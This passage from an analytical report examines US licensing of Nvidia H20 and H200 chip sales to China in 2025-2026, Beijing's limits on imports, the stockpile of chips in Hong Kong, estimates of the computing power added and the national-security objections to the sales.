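| Tariffs | 10-point cut in the fentanyl tariff; higher reciprocal tariffs suspended | Cut made in November 2025, but over by February 2026 | None stated |
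| Chip-design software and ethane | Removal of the 2025 curbs | Curbs lifted in July 2025 | Separate from AI chips; traded for rare-earth licences |
| Affiliates rule | One-year suspension | Suspended in November 2025; truce extended to January 2027 | Traded for suspension of the October controls |
| AI chip licences | H20 in July 2025, H200 in December 2025; neither in the published trade terms | Licences granted for both; Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026 | H20 possibly a sweetener; no stated exchange for the H200 |

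Global Trade Alert, a project that tracks trade measures, lists the US cut to the fentanyl tariff as ending on 22 February 2026 but gives no reason. The Supreme Court ruled against emergency tariffs that month, so the cut probably ended because the tariff itself did. If so, the ruling gave China part of what it would otherwise have had to bargain for.

It is less certain whether the affiliates rule will stay suspended after the first year. Bessent extended the whole Busan arrangement, which should include the rule's suspension, but ChinaTechNews's report of his announcement did not mention the rule. A year earlier, China's commerce ministry had said that the two countries would keep discussing what should happen after the suspension, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025).

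China kept its promises on soybeans most reliably. It could buy them without losing leverage, and because the purchases ran until 2028, it could also threaten to stop. Easing the supply of rare earths would reduce its leverage, because American manufacturers could use each easing to build up stocks. "They won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once," Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters of China's approach. Holding some concessions back gave China a way to respond if the US became tougher.

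Some analysts count the chip sales among China's gains from this diplomacy. Dan Wang, China director at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Reuters that China had secured "the easing of the technology embargo" while the United States had gained nothing strategically. This assessment is too harsh if it covers the October controls, since American and other manufacturers would have been much worse off had China enforced them. It is more accurate for chips, because China could buy or refuse the H20 and H200 without having to give anything specific in return for that choice.

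### What Beijing asked for and did not get

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted the US to relax export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as part of a trade deal (relayed in Free Malaysia Today, *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal*, 2025). These controls were making it hard for Huawei to build its own AI chips.

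Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) reports that an insider told the newspaper that relaxing the controls would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC", China's main chip manufacturer. It would also have undercut the administration's case for selling the H20 as an alternative to Huawei's chips.

China had asked for HBM, a component that would help it make AI chips, but the Busan terms did not include it. Trump approved the H200, a finished Nvidia chip that would compete with the ones China was trying to make. The H200 contains an advanced form of HBM, but because the memory is built into the chip, it does not help Huawei's production.

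## Why did China refuse most of the chips?

Chinese regulators began discouraging purchases of the H20 within weeks of the US decision to allow its sale, and they later let in only small numbers of H200s. These refusals matter because the administration's main strategic argument for selling was that Chinese developers would stay dependent on Nvidia.

### The dependence argument

Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, its software platform. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is newer, and in July 2025 Rhodium Group analysts judged CUDA "far easier to deploy and maintain". A company that switches from Nvidia to Huawei has to adapt and retest its code as well as replace its machines.

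Lutnick, Sacks and Huang each stressed a different part of the argument. Lutnick talked about developers. He wanted Chinese companies to keep using American technology "because they still rely upon it", as Quartz quoted him. Sacks wanted American firms to take market share from Huawei, and Huang told Trump that the whole world should run on American chips. Put together, their case has four steps:

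1. Chinese companies that are free to choose will buy Nvidia's chips, because they are better.
2. Their engineers keep writing code for CUDA, so leaving Nvidia becomes more expensive every year.
3. Huawei loses the sales that would pay for better chips, and the users who would help it improve its software.
4. A weaker Huawei has less to offer customers in other countries.

Dependence on American chips would also give Washington leverage, because cutting off the supply later would do China more harm. Officials in Beijing could see this too, especially after the United States cut off the H20 without warning in April 2025.

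The Rhodium analysts doubted the argument from the start. They expected Chinese companies to buy H20s eagerly but to keep supporting Huawei in case of another American crackdown. Huawei was also reportedly working on translation software that would let programs written for CUDA run on its own Ascend chips. It had done something similar with phones. Its HarmonyOS operating system at first ran Android apps, which gave developers time to write new versions before Huawei launched a system without Android in 2024. A company could likewise run its CUDA programs on Huawei chips while its engineers learned CANN. The analysts thought the technical challenges were substantial, but they also thought Beijing, Huawei and Chinese developers all had reason to support the effort.

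They also pointed out that the argument assumed Beijing would not interfere. Its options included cybersecurity reviews and rules that favour domestic suppliers in important industries. In 2024 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, introduced energy-efficiency rules that technically barred data centres from installing the H20. The analysts wrote that even if officials did not enforce such rules, they were a sign that Beijing intended to shift the market towards Huawei over time.

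### What regulators did in 2025

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that it would get its licences, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain alleged security flaws in the H20. The alleged flaws included "backdoors", hidden features that would let an outsider track a chip or shut it down. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

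The lawmakers' proposal, the Chip Security Act, was then before Congress and would have required chipmakers to verify that each chip stayed where it was authorised to be. According to Rhodium, chipmakers could have used tracking technology in the chip or regular inspections, and recent amendments favoured inspections. The bill gave Chinese officials reasonable grounds to worry about future chips, but it was not evidence that the H20 already contained a backdoor.

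In August, Chinese officials told large technology companies to stop ordering H20s, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. Nvidia had only just begun to receive its American licences, so this instruction largely explains why it earned so little from them.

Regulators took two more steps in September. On the 15th, the State Administration for Market Regulation announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antitrust law. The case concerned conditions the agency set in 2020 when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking equipment maker. Two days later, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D.

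Few Chinese companies wanted the RTX Pro 6000D, so losing it hurt them less than it might seem. They were hoping that Washington would allow something more powerful, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026), and they thought the card too expensive for its performance, according to *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026). The H20 is a better test of whether Beijing was willing to give up chips that Chinese companies wanted, because they had rushed to order it earlier in the year.

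The agencies' security summons and antitrust case were public, but their instructions to stop buying were private and are known only from press reports citing unnamed people.

### How China limited the H200

China also resisted the H200. In January 2026, the week BIS published its rule for the chip, Chinese customs officials told their agents not to let it in, Reuters reported. American licensing terms were also delaying sales then, but by May the United States had cleared about ten buyers and Nvidia still had no revenue from the chip in China. Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said, "We are uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country" (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026).

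Beijing eased its position in July. The Information reported on July 8 that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy some H200s. Each company had to say how many it needed and why. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that a source separately told the South China Morning Post that the government planned to let selected companies buy limited numbers.

The total might be under 200,000 chips, roughly a quarter of the 750,000 that ten buyers could have bought under the American limits reported in May. The Straits Times noted that a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

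The government also reportedly wanted companies to use H200s for training and Chinese processors for inference. Accounts differ on how strict this was. Reuters later described it as giving Chinese chips priority, while 권 (2026), in *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진*, described it as an obligation.

This division of work made sense for a government that wanted to build up its own chipmakers. Chinese companies had the most trouble replacing Nvidia's chips for training. Weaker chips can still run finished models, and demand for inference grows with the number of users, so reserving that work for Chinese chipmakers would give them a large and growing market. Companies applying for H200s had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do, so officials would also have learned where domestic chips still fell short.

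On 14 July, Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong despite approval (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

The first sizeable deliveries were reported in August. Two people told the Financial Times that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in the preceding weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The NDRC was approving each purchase individually. The Financial Times reported that the United States would let each company buy up to 100,000 chips, while Reuters had put the limit at 75,000 in May. Each company had therefore received about 10% to 13% of its limit.

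Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep most of the remaining chips outside the mainland, and directed them to Hong Kong. The city is part of China but has its own customs border, so companies could use chips there without formally importing them into the mainland. But Hong Kong could not power most of the licensed chips, according to Tom's Hardware. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would draw up to 70 megawatts, not including the rest of the servers or the cooling.

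### The stockpile in Hong Kong

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that by early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. The Reuters story, which AsiaOne carried as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), is the most detailed account of how Beijing's limits worked in practice.

Beijing had let some chips in over recent months but had not approved large-scale imports. One of Reuters' sources said that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. The August delivery to ByteDance and Tencent therefore seems to have been typical rather than the start of much larger shipments. Even if ten companies had each received that many, the total would have been 100,000, a sixth of the stockpile.

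Three people said small quantities also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, but they did not say how many chips. Nvidia, the Chinese ministries involved, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent did not respond to Reuters' questions.

If Kessler's July statement was accurate, most of the stockpile must have arrived in less than four months. In August the Financial Times had reported that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers. Sellers had apparently moved chips close to their buyers, hoping Beijing would let the chips in.

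Prices on the mainland show how badly companies wanted the chips. One of Reuters' sources said that at the end of October a seller was offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than 750,000 yuan per chip, including its share of the server. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

A year earlier, the United States still barred H200 sales to China, and buyers there had to rely on the unofficial market. The unofficial price roughly tripled during the year in which Washington made the sales legal. The evidence for this increase is weak because it comes from a single source, and rapidly growing demand for AI computing everywhere could also have raised the price. But if American approval had led to large imports, the H200 should have become easier to buy in China, and the unofficial price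 would probably have risen less or fallen.

### Why Beijing held back

Chinese authorities have said little publicly about why they refused most of the chips. The internet regulator raised security concerns, and the market regulator cited competition law. When Bloomberg asked about the H200 in July 2026, Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang said China opposed the "politicisation, instrumentalisation, and weaponisation" of technology and trade. Liu called China's position on American chip exports consistent but did not explain why China was restricting its own imports. Other explanations come from analysts and unnamed sources.

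**Self-reliance** explains more of the evidence than any other motive. Beijing has long wanted a domestic chip industry, and officials worried that an influx of American processors would hold it back, according to The Straits Times. The Rhodium analysts said Beijing wanted to avoid leaving China's security and economy at the mercy of its main adversary. This motive can explain both why Beijing resisted several Nvidia chips over more than a year and why it made exceptions. Analysts quoted by Feng thought the July approvals would "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers developed better products. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer, said Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap in computing power in the near term.

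**Protecting Huawei** is closely related, since Huawei was the leading domestic supplier. It needed little protection while demand exceeded what it could make, but Nvidia's sales could hurt it later. If Chinese companies filled their data centres with Nvidia chips, their engineers would have less reason to learn Huawei's CANN software, and Huawei might find it harder to win those companies over once it could produce more. Reserving inference for Chinese chips and keeping most of the H200s off the mainland would both help prevent this.

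**Security fears** were probably sincere to some degree. The United States had discussed tracking the chips, and a government planning for conflict with Washington would not want its military or power grid to rely on American chips. But fear of backdoors does not explain the pattern of approvals well. China's most important AI companies were among those allowed to buy H200s, and training a leading model is an important use. A backdoor would also work on chips in Hong Kong. The security explanation is more convincing for government and military systems than for ByteDance's data centres.

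The **bargaining** explanation fits the antitrust case best. The market regulator opened its investigation in December 2024, a week after the Biden administration tightened chip controls, and announced its finding while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid. According to the White House, China later agreed at Busan to end its investigations of American chip companies. There is much less evidence of a bargaining motive for the H200. Beijing may have hoped that refusing it would lead the US to offer Blackwells or the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei needed. But it did not publicly say what it wanted in exchange for letting the H200 in, and it kept the limits through three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026.

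**Offence** at Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" was one explanation. The word recalls the 19th-century opium trade, in which British merchants sold the drug in China and Britain went to war to keep the market open. The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese leaders found the remark "insulting", and TechRadar linked it to the tighter restrictions on the H20. The offence may well have made officials act faster, but it cannot have been the main cause, because the energy rules that disfavoured the H20 were already a year old and the limits on the H200 lasted long after the remark. Lutnick had also told Beijing that the sales were meant to make China dependent, which gave officials reason to object however politely he put it.

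Beijing's decisions in July and August 2026 suggest that it was also responding to its own companies. Two people told The Information that soaring demand for AI processors had helped persuade officials to allow some H200s. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* attributed the August easing to pressure from TikTok's owner and to fear of American progress in AI. Beijing chose to ration the chips rather than keep Nvidia out entirely, which would have slowed the companies it was counting on to compete with the United States.

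### What Chinese companies wanted to buy

The companies' own preferences became clearer in the autumn, when they began ordering the RTX Pro 5500, a Nvidia card for powerful professional computers and one of the strongest Nvidia products that complied with American export limits. The Chinese industry ministry had asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others how many they planned to buy, and had told some companies that it intended to approve the purchases, according to a report by The Information, summarised by Reuters in *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (AsiaOne, 2026).

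ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of the chips, two people told Reuters, which published the figure in October. At about $11,400 each, those chips had a combined list price of over $35 billion. Orders from all Chinese customers passed 6 million chips, according to BNN Bloomberg, which carried the story as *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). At the same price, 6 million chips would be worth about $68 billion.

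Nvidia could not make nearly that many. One source said the company expected to produce at most 3 million worldwide in 2027, and another said Nvidia had told partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for. For the three large companies, that would be between 150,000 and 300,000 cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* later put the share at about 1%, which would be roughly 60,000 cards for the whole country.

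Companies probably ordered more cards than they needed. Nvidia had not guaranteed delivery, and buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have good reason to ask for more. Two of the sources also expected Nvidia to give much of its manufacturing capacity at TSMC to Rubin, its next data-centre generation, leaving customers to compete for the rest. At least one order is public, however. On 13 October a company listed in Shenzhen disclosed that it would buy 20,000 of the cards, worth about $228 million at the reported price, but warned investors that shortages and foreign restrictions might delay or reduce the delivery.

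The situation has also changed since 2025. According to 권, the RTX Pro 5500 performs about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D, which Chinese companies had mostly ignored. Nvidia had since stopped making the 6000D, whose price in China had doubled. The companies had given up waiting for Washington to allow something better, according to Stan, and computing power was still scarce.

They planned to use the new cards mainly for inference, which is hard to reconcile with a firm policy of reserving inference for Chinese processors. Beijing may have concluded that domestic chipmakers could not supply enough, or it may have been willing to exempt a workstation card that threatened Huawei's data-centre business less. In either case, it seems to have treated the division between training and inference as an aim it could relax when supply was short.

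### How well the dependence argument held up

Lutnick, Sacks and Huang were largely right about what Chinese companies wanted. The companies still ordered Nvidia's products in huge numbers and paid high prices for H200s on the unofficial market more than three years after the first American controls, and after a year of official pressure to buy Chinese chips.

The argument failed because dependence could deepen only if Chinese firms kept buying Nvidia chips in large quantities, and Beijing would not let them. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. American controls caused a good part of that fall. In September 2026, a company spokesperson said Nvidia faced both "outdated US export controls" and "China's own limits on US imports". But Nvidia did not regain the market after the US eased its controls on the H20 and H200.

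In one respect, the refusals support the reasoning behind the sales. Chinese officials apparently agreed with Sacks that large sales of Nvidia chips would hurt domestic chipmakers, and they refused most of the chips for that reason. A strategy of making a rival dependent works best when the rival does not notice it or cannot do without the product. China noticed, and it had enough domestic chips, older Nvidia chips and chosen imports to tolerate a shortage.

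Chinese companies still partly depended on American chips for training, and Beijing accepted that they needed H200s. This gave the United States less influence than proponents of the dependence argument expected, because China was limiting the quantity and trying to replace the chips. A future American cutoff would hurt companies training new models on H200s, but it would not stop most of China's AI services if those ran on domestic processors.

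China might have become more dependent on American technology if US policy had been steadier. The Rhodium analysts thought that keeping China dependent had been a workable strategy before the controls of October 2022, when Chinese companies had less reason to expect a sudden cutoff. By the time the administration tried to revive that strategy, Chinese companies had been through three rounds of restrictions, the latest only three months before officials promised to license the H20 again.

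## How much computing power did the sales add?

American approvals are a poor measure of how much computing power China gained, because Beijing kept most of the chips out. In the first five months of the H200 policy, companies applied to send 3.4 million advanced chips to China, and BIS approved about 880,000. By the time Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026, probably no more than about 100,000 had reached mainland companies through official channels.

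### From application to delivery

The best figures come from a BIS summary dated 11 May, which is among the licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026 (J News Network, *House panel releases records*, 2026). By 11 May, companies had asked to export 3,444,160 H200s and MI325Xs, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or 26%, across 21 applications.

On 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump announced the policy, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries. The total requested across all applications may overstate demand, because companies had reason to ask for more than they expected to get, and several suppliers may have applied to serve the same customer.

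The 879,868 is a count for mid-May, and the number approved kept growing afterward. In July, Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported that a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other Chinese firms were among the latest to win approval.

A licence only permits a sale, and deliveries came much later. In late February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In the May records, BIS still marked the approved licences "Approved, not shipped". In July Kessler described exports as "minimal". In August Nvidia left data-centre computing sales to China out of its forecast for the quarter ending on 25 October.

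Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China that quarter. On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company was no longer shipping them.

### How many chips $2.4 billion would buy

Nvidia did not say how many chips it had sold, but a price gives a rough number. A Chinese university's purchase record of 21 October lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026). That is roughly $65,000:

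$2.4 billion ÷ $65,000 = about 37,000 chips

The real number was probably higher, because Nvidia's own price was almost certainly lower than what the university paid. The university bought at a mainland price during a shortage, and that price would include any reseller's profit. If Nvidia charged $30,000 a chip, the revenue would represent 80,000 chips; at $20,000, it would represent 120,000. Both prices are assumptions, and the revenue may include some H20s or other Hopper products, but the range fits Reuters' report that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

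The $2.4 billion figure does not fit the stockpile of about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. If Nvidia had sold all of them for that amount, it would have charged only $4,000 each, about a sixteenth of what the university paid.

The most likely explanation is that Nvidia still owned most of the stockpile. A company normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, so Nvidia would record no revenue from moving its own chips closer to customers. Much of the stockpile may have been the roughly 500,000 H200s that Nvidia still held in August, according to Tom's Hardware.

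Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Nvidia might have sold the chips in a different quarter, but Kessler said that very few had gone out by mid-July, and the company's forecast for the quarter after October included no licensed Hopper sales. Distributors might have owned the chips, but Nvidia would then normally have recorded its sales to them. The stockpile might also have been smaller than Reuters' two unnamed sources believed. Nvidia later referred to "the limited shipments we made under the H200 program", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), and 600,000 would be more than two-thirds of the chips BIS had approved by May.

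The number of H200s "shipped" depends on whether the word means moved out of the United States or sold. Nvidia and its partners may have moved 600,000 or more out of the country, while Nvidia sold perhaps 40,000 to 120,000.

### What the H20 and MI308 added

The chips that Washington allowed again in August 2025 added much less. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Large orders did not come because of geopolitics and stronger competition in China, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call. By late January 2026, Nvidia's total sales under the August licences had reached only about $60 million.

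Nvidia's $60 million of H20 sales after the block ended would amount to 5,000 chips at an assumed $12,000 each. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's processing score, so together they would equal about 750 H100s. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the block took effect. At the same assumed price, those sales equalled about 57,000 H100s, or about 75 times as much computing power.

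AMD did somewhat better, reporting about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025. If those buyers got as much processing power per dollar as H20 buyers did, they gained the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s.

### The totals in H100 equivalents

Analysts often compare different chips by converting them into H100 equivalents. Using TPP scores, the conversion is

H100 equivalents = number of chips × (TPP of the chip ÷ 15,800)

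An H200 counts as one H100, because the two have the same score. An MI325X, at about 20,900, counts as 1.32. The published total does not separate the two models, but the extremes are easy to calculate:

- If all the approved chips were H200s: 879,868 × 1 = about 880,000
- If all were MI325Xs: 879,868 × 1.32 = about 1.16 million

The true figure is probably closer to the lower one, since Nvidia sells far more AI chips than AMD. Both figures measure arithmetic speed, but the H200 has 1.43 times the memory bandwidth of the H100, so for inference 880,000 H200s could do the work of up to 1.26 million H100s.

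The table uses arithmetic speed throughout. The range for Huawei is based on the estimates of 200,000 and 700,000 chips for 2025 and counts every chip as an Ascend 910C with a score of about 12,000. If some of the chips were weaker models, the range is too high.

| Quantity | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Sought by exporters, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 to 4.6 million |
| Approved by BIS in the same period | 880,000 to 1.16 million |
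| H200s stored in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Sold by Nvidia, quarter to 25 October 2026 | about 37,000 to 120,000 |
| H20s sold under the August 2025 licences | about 750 |
| Huawei's output in 2025 | about 150,000 to 530,000 |
| American purchases of H200s and MI325Xs in 2025 | at least 1.8 million |

If 100,000 H200s reached the mainland, they added computing power equal to between a fifth and two-thirds of what Huawei produced in 2025. The lower end is the better guide for 2026 because Huawei was expanding.

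CNAS had expected Chinese factories to make fewer than about 445,000 chips in 2026, less than half of the roughly 890,000 that the American cap might allow. If the Chinese chips were about as powerful as H200s, importing 100,000 H200s would add a little under a quarter to the computing power of 445,000 Chinese chips.

As a separate check, the licensed Hopper sales can be compared with McGuire's generous estimate for Huawei, which is 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026. The sales came to $2.4 billion, or 0.8% of Nvidia's revenue of about $294 billion over the three quarters to October. That is a fifth of Huawei's 4%. Revenue only roughly tracks computing power, and Hoppers provide less of it per dollar than newer chips, so the true fraction was probably somewhat lower.

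American companies were far ahead by any of these measures. Their 2025 purchases of H200s and MI325Xs were about 18 times what seems to have reached mainland China, not counting their H100s, Blackwells and the chips that Google and others design for themselves.

### How the forecasts held up

Research institutes had tried to estimate the effect of chip sales in advance. They predicted what the US government would allow more accurately than what China would receive.

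IAPS had estimated from American sales in 2025 that the 50% cap would allow about 890,000 chips for China. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868, about 1% fewer. The match may be partly luck, because the estimate left out earlier sales and the cap applies to each model separately, but it suggests that BIS approved roughly as many chips as the rule allowed. Far fewer chips were delivered, which does not contradict the estimate because IAPS was calculating the maximum allowed.

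Adamson and colleagues, at the Institute for Progress, compared how much computing power each country would acquire in 2026 with and without exports. Trump refused to allow exports of the B30A, so their scenario for that chip was not directly tested. But the scenario assumed that China would buy a quarter of Nvidia's output, which looks much too high given that Beijing was rationing purchases. Licensed Hopper chips made up only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue even in their best quarter.

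Their scenario without exports is still a useful baseline for the H200. In it, all of China's new computing power comes from Chinese chips, and the American advantage is 31 to one. If H200 deliveries added a fifth to China's new computing power, the advantage would fall to about 26 (31 ÷ 1.2). If China had let in all the chips BIS approved, and CNAS was right that this was more than twice domestic output, the advantage would have fallen to about ten (31 ÷ 3). These rough figures combine estimates from different institutes, but they suggest that the approvals could have changed the balance considerably and that the deliveries changed it only a little.

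ITIF best anticipated the deliveries by arguing that Beijing preferred Chinese chips, though it did not forecast a number. Adamson and colleagues also saw that Beijing might limit imports, but they did not include this in their quantitative scenarios. The estimated effect on the American lead would have been smaller if they had.

### The security objection

Critics of the sales argue that Chinese companies have skilled researchers but too few advanced chips, so selling them chips eases the main constraint on Chinese AI. At a congressional hearing in January 2026, lawmakers and expert witnesses played down fears that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but all warned about wider Chinese access to advanced chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

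The objection then depends on how easily chips move between uses. A cluster can train a shopping assistant in the morning and a model that analyses satellite images in the afternoon. The hardware would be the same, so an outside inspector would see no difference. H200s could also help China's military indirectly. If Alibaba moved its commercial services onto H200s, it would need fewer Chinese chips, leaving more for military users to buy.

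A Chinese company might train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time, for ordinary business reasons, but the model could also be useful for cyberattacks or weapons research. If the company released it openly, the military could download it. The January rule's limits on passing on trained models would do little about a model that a chip buyer developed for itself and published.

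Members of both parties made versions of this case. In December 2025, Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Warren demanded information on the planned sales, citing the chips' military uses, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025). Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, wanted to write stricter limits into law. "We want to get to the point of no Chinese military end-users," he said in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026).

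Supporters of the sales answered mainly by citing the licensing process and the small volumes. The Commerce Department said its rule imposed "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). BIS said it consulted several agencies. Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions. The approvals in the May summary cannot have taken that long, since BIS had granted them within about five months of Nvidia's December application to supply Tencent, but Nvidia may have been counting later licences too.

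BIS approved only about one chip in four. Companies had asked for almost four times as many chips as IAPS thought the rule would permit, so the cap kept BIS from approving most of them however lightly it examined each buyer. The approval rate is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought.

Rasgon also said that shipments to China were "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market. Patrick Moorhead, another analyst, attributed the low sales to Beijing's import limits. Both were right about the sales, but neither point justifies the decision to grant the licences. If China had opened its market in June, companies could have imported nearly 880,000 chips under approvals BIS had already given.

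A number of chips that is small for a country can also matter for a single project. A company with 10,000 H200s could build a machine well above the American threshold for a supercomputer, which Moolenaar had put at about 4,550 of the weaker H20s. The machine would still be a small cluster by the standards of leading American AI companies.

There is no public evidence that China's military used any of the licensed H200s. That absence is only weak evidence that it didn't, because no outsider can routinely see what runs on the chips. The military's reasons for distrusting American chips in wartime also apply less to research or weapons design.

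### The buyers on the Pentagon's list

The records gave critics a more specific complaint. Four of the approved buyers appear on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies, which names firms that it believes have ties to China's armed forces:

- **Tencent and its subsidiaries:** 150,000 chips
- **Alibaba:** 75,000
- **Baidu**, a search and AI company: 43,000
- **BYD**, a carmaker: 4,000

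Together, the four companies were approved for 272,000 chips, 31% of the total. McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips "sent to China" had gone to such companies, and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. His percentage is correct for approvals, but he was wrong to say the chips had been sent. Tencent, which had the largest approval of the four, had received only about 10,000 chips by August, 7% of its allowance.

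The timing also weakens the complaint somewhat. The Pentagon added some approved companies to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, Bloomberg Law reported, according to Inquisitr. BIS could not have consulted those listings, though it could have looked at the same evidence as the Pentagon.

A place on the list also does not show that a company would use these particular chips for military work. Tencent and Alibaba run large consumer businesses and could easily use 10,000 H200s for civilian work. The listing is better evidence that the Pentagon and the Commerce Department judged the same companies differently. The Pentagon treated them as tied to the military, while the Commerce Department accepted that they could buy chips under a rule that bars military users.

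The records also raise doubts about how closely BIS examined the companies handling the sales. Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called "fake companies". The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and links to companies under national-security sanctions, and neither replied to CNBC's questions. Mast did not say whether BIS had approved sales through them. The committee said that every Nvidia and AMD application rated as "low" the risk that chips would be diverted to someone other than the stated buyer. If so, the ratings can't have helped officials tell risky applications from safe ones. Meeks said BIS seemed to have approved the licences "with little scrutiny".

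### Computing power rented abroad

Besides buying chips directly, Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in other countries. A data-centre company in Southeast Asia, for example, could buy Blackwells and let a Chinese AI company use them over the internet. American rules restricted the sale of such chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, but until November 2026 a gap in the rules let those companies rent the chips from someone else.

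For a Chinese AI developer, renting chips outside China had two advantages over the H200 programme. Beijing's import limits did not stop it, and the developer could use a newer generation of chips than Washington would let it buy. By the BIS score, a B300 has about 3.8 times the computing power of an H100 or H200. Renting 10,000 B300s would therefore provide the computing power of about 38,000 H200s, nearly four times what Tencent or ByteDance had received by August.

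There is no reliable public total for this rented computing power, but Nvidia's accounts suggest that Chinese demand extended well beyond the licensed chips. Customers in China and Hong Kong provided about 9.5% of its revenue in the quarter to October, according to Inquisitr:

- Revenue from these customers: $115.8 billion × 9.5% = about $11.0 billion
- Licensed Hopper products: $2.4 billion
- Everything else: about $8.6 billion

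Gaming cards and other products outside the data-centre business can explain only part of the remainder. Nvidia's worldwide revenue from these products was only $8.2 billion (its total revenue minus its $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue). Even if customers in China and Hong Kong had bought all of them, about $400 million would remain unexplained. They almost certainly bought only a fraction, so they must have spent billions of dollars on other data-centre products.

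Some of this was probably networking equipment or weaker cards that needed no licence. If Nvidia counts customers by where they are based, some may also have been chips for sites outside China. The figure would still exclude much of the computing power that Chinese companies rent, because a Malaysian company that rents chips to a Chinese one would count as a Malaysian customer. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, wrote in November that Nvidia "did nothing to assuage growing concerns" about its sales to Asian data centres that serve Chinese AI companies.

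China's military would be less likely to put secret work on rented chips, which a foreign company owns and could monitor, than on imported ones. Washington can also restrict access to rented chips later, but it cannot take back an H200 already installed in Shenzhen. However, a rented Blackwell is more useful than an imported H200 for training a frontier model. BIS moved to close the rental gap on 16 November, the day before Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips.

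## Did the relaxation last?

The policy of licensing H200 sales to China was still in force in early December 2026, but Nvidia had stopped selling the chips there. By then the administration had also restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad, and Congress was close to banning sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

### From Huang's resignation to Nvidia's halt

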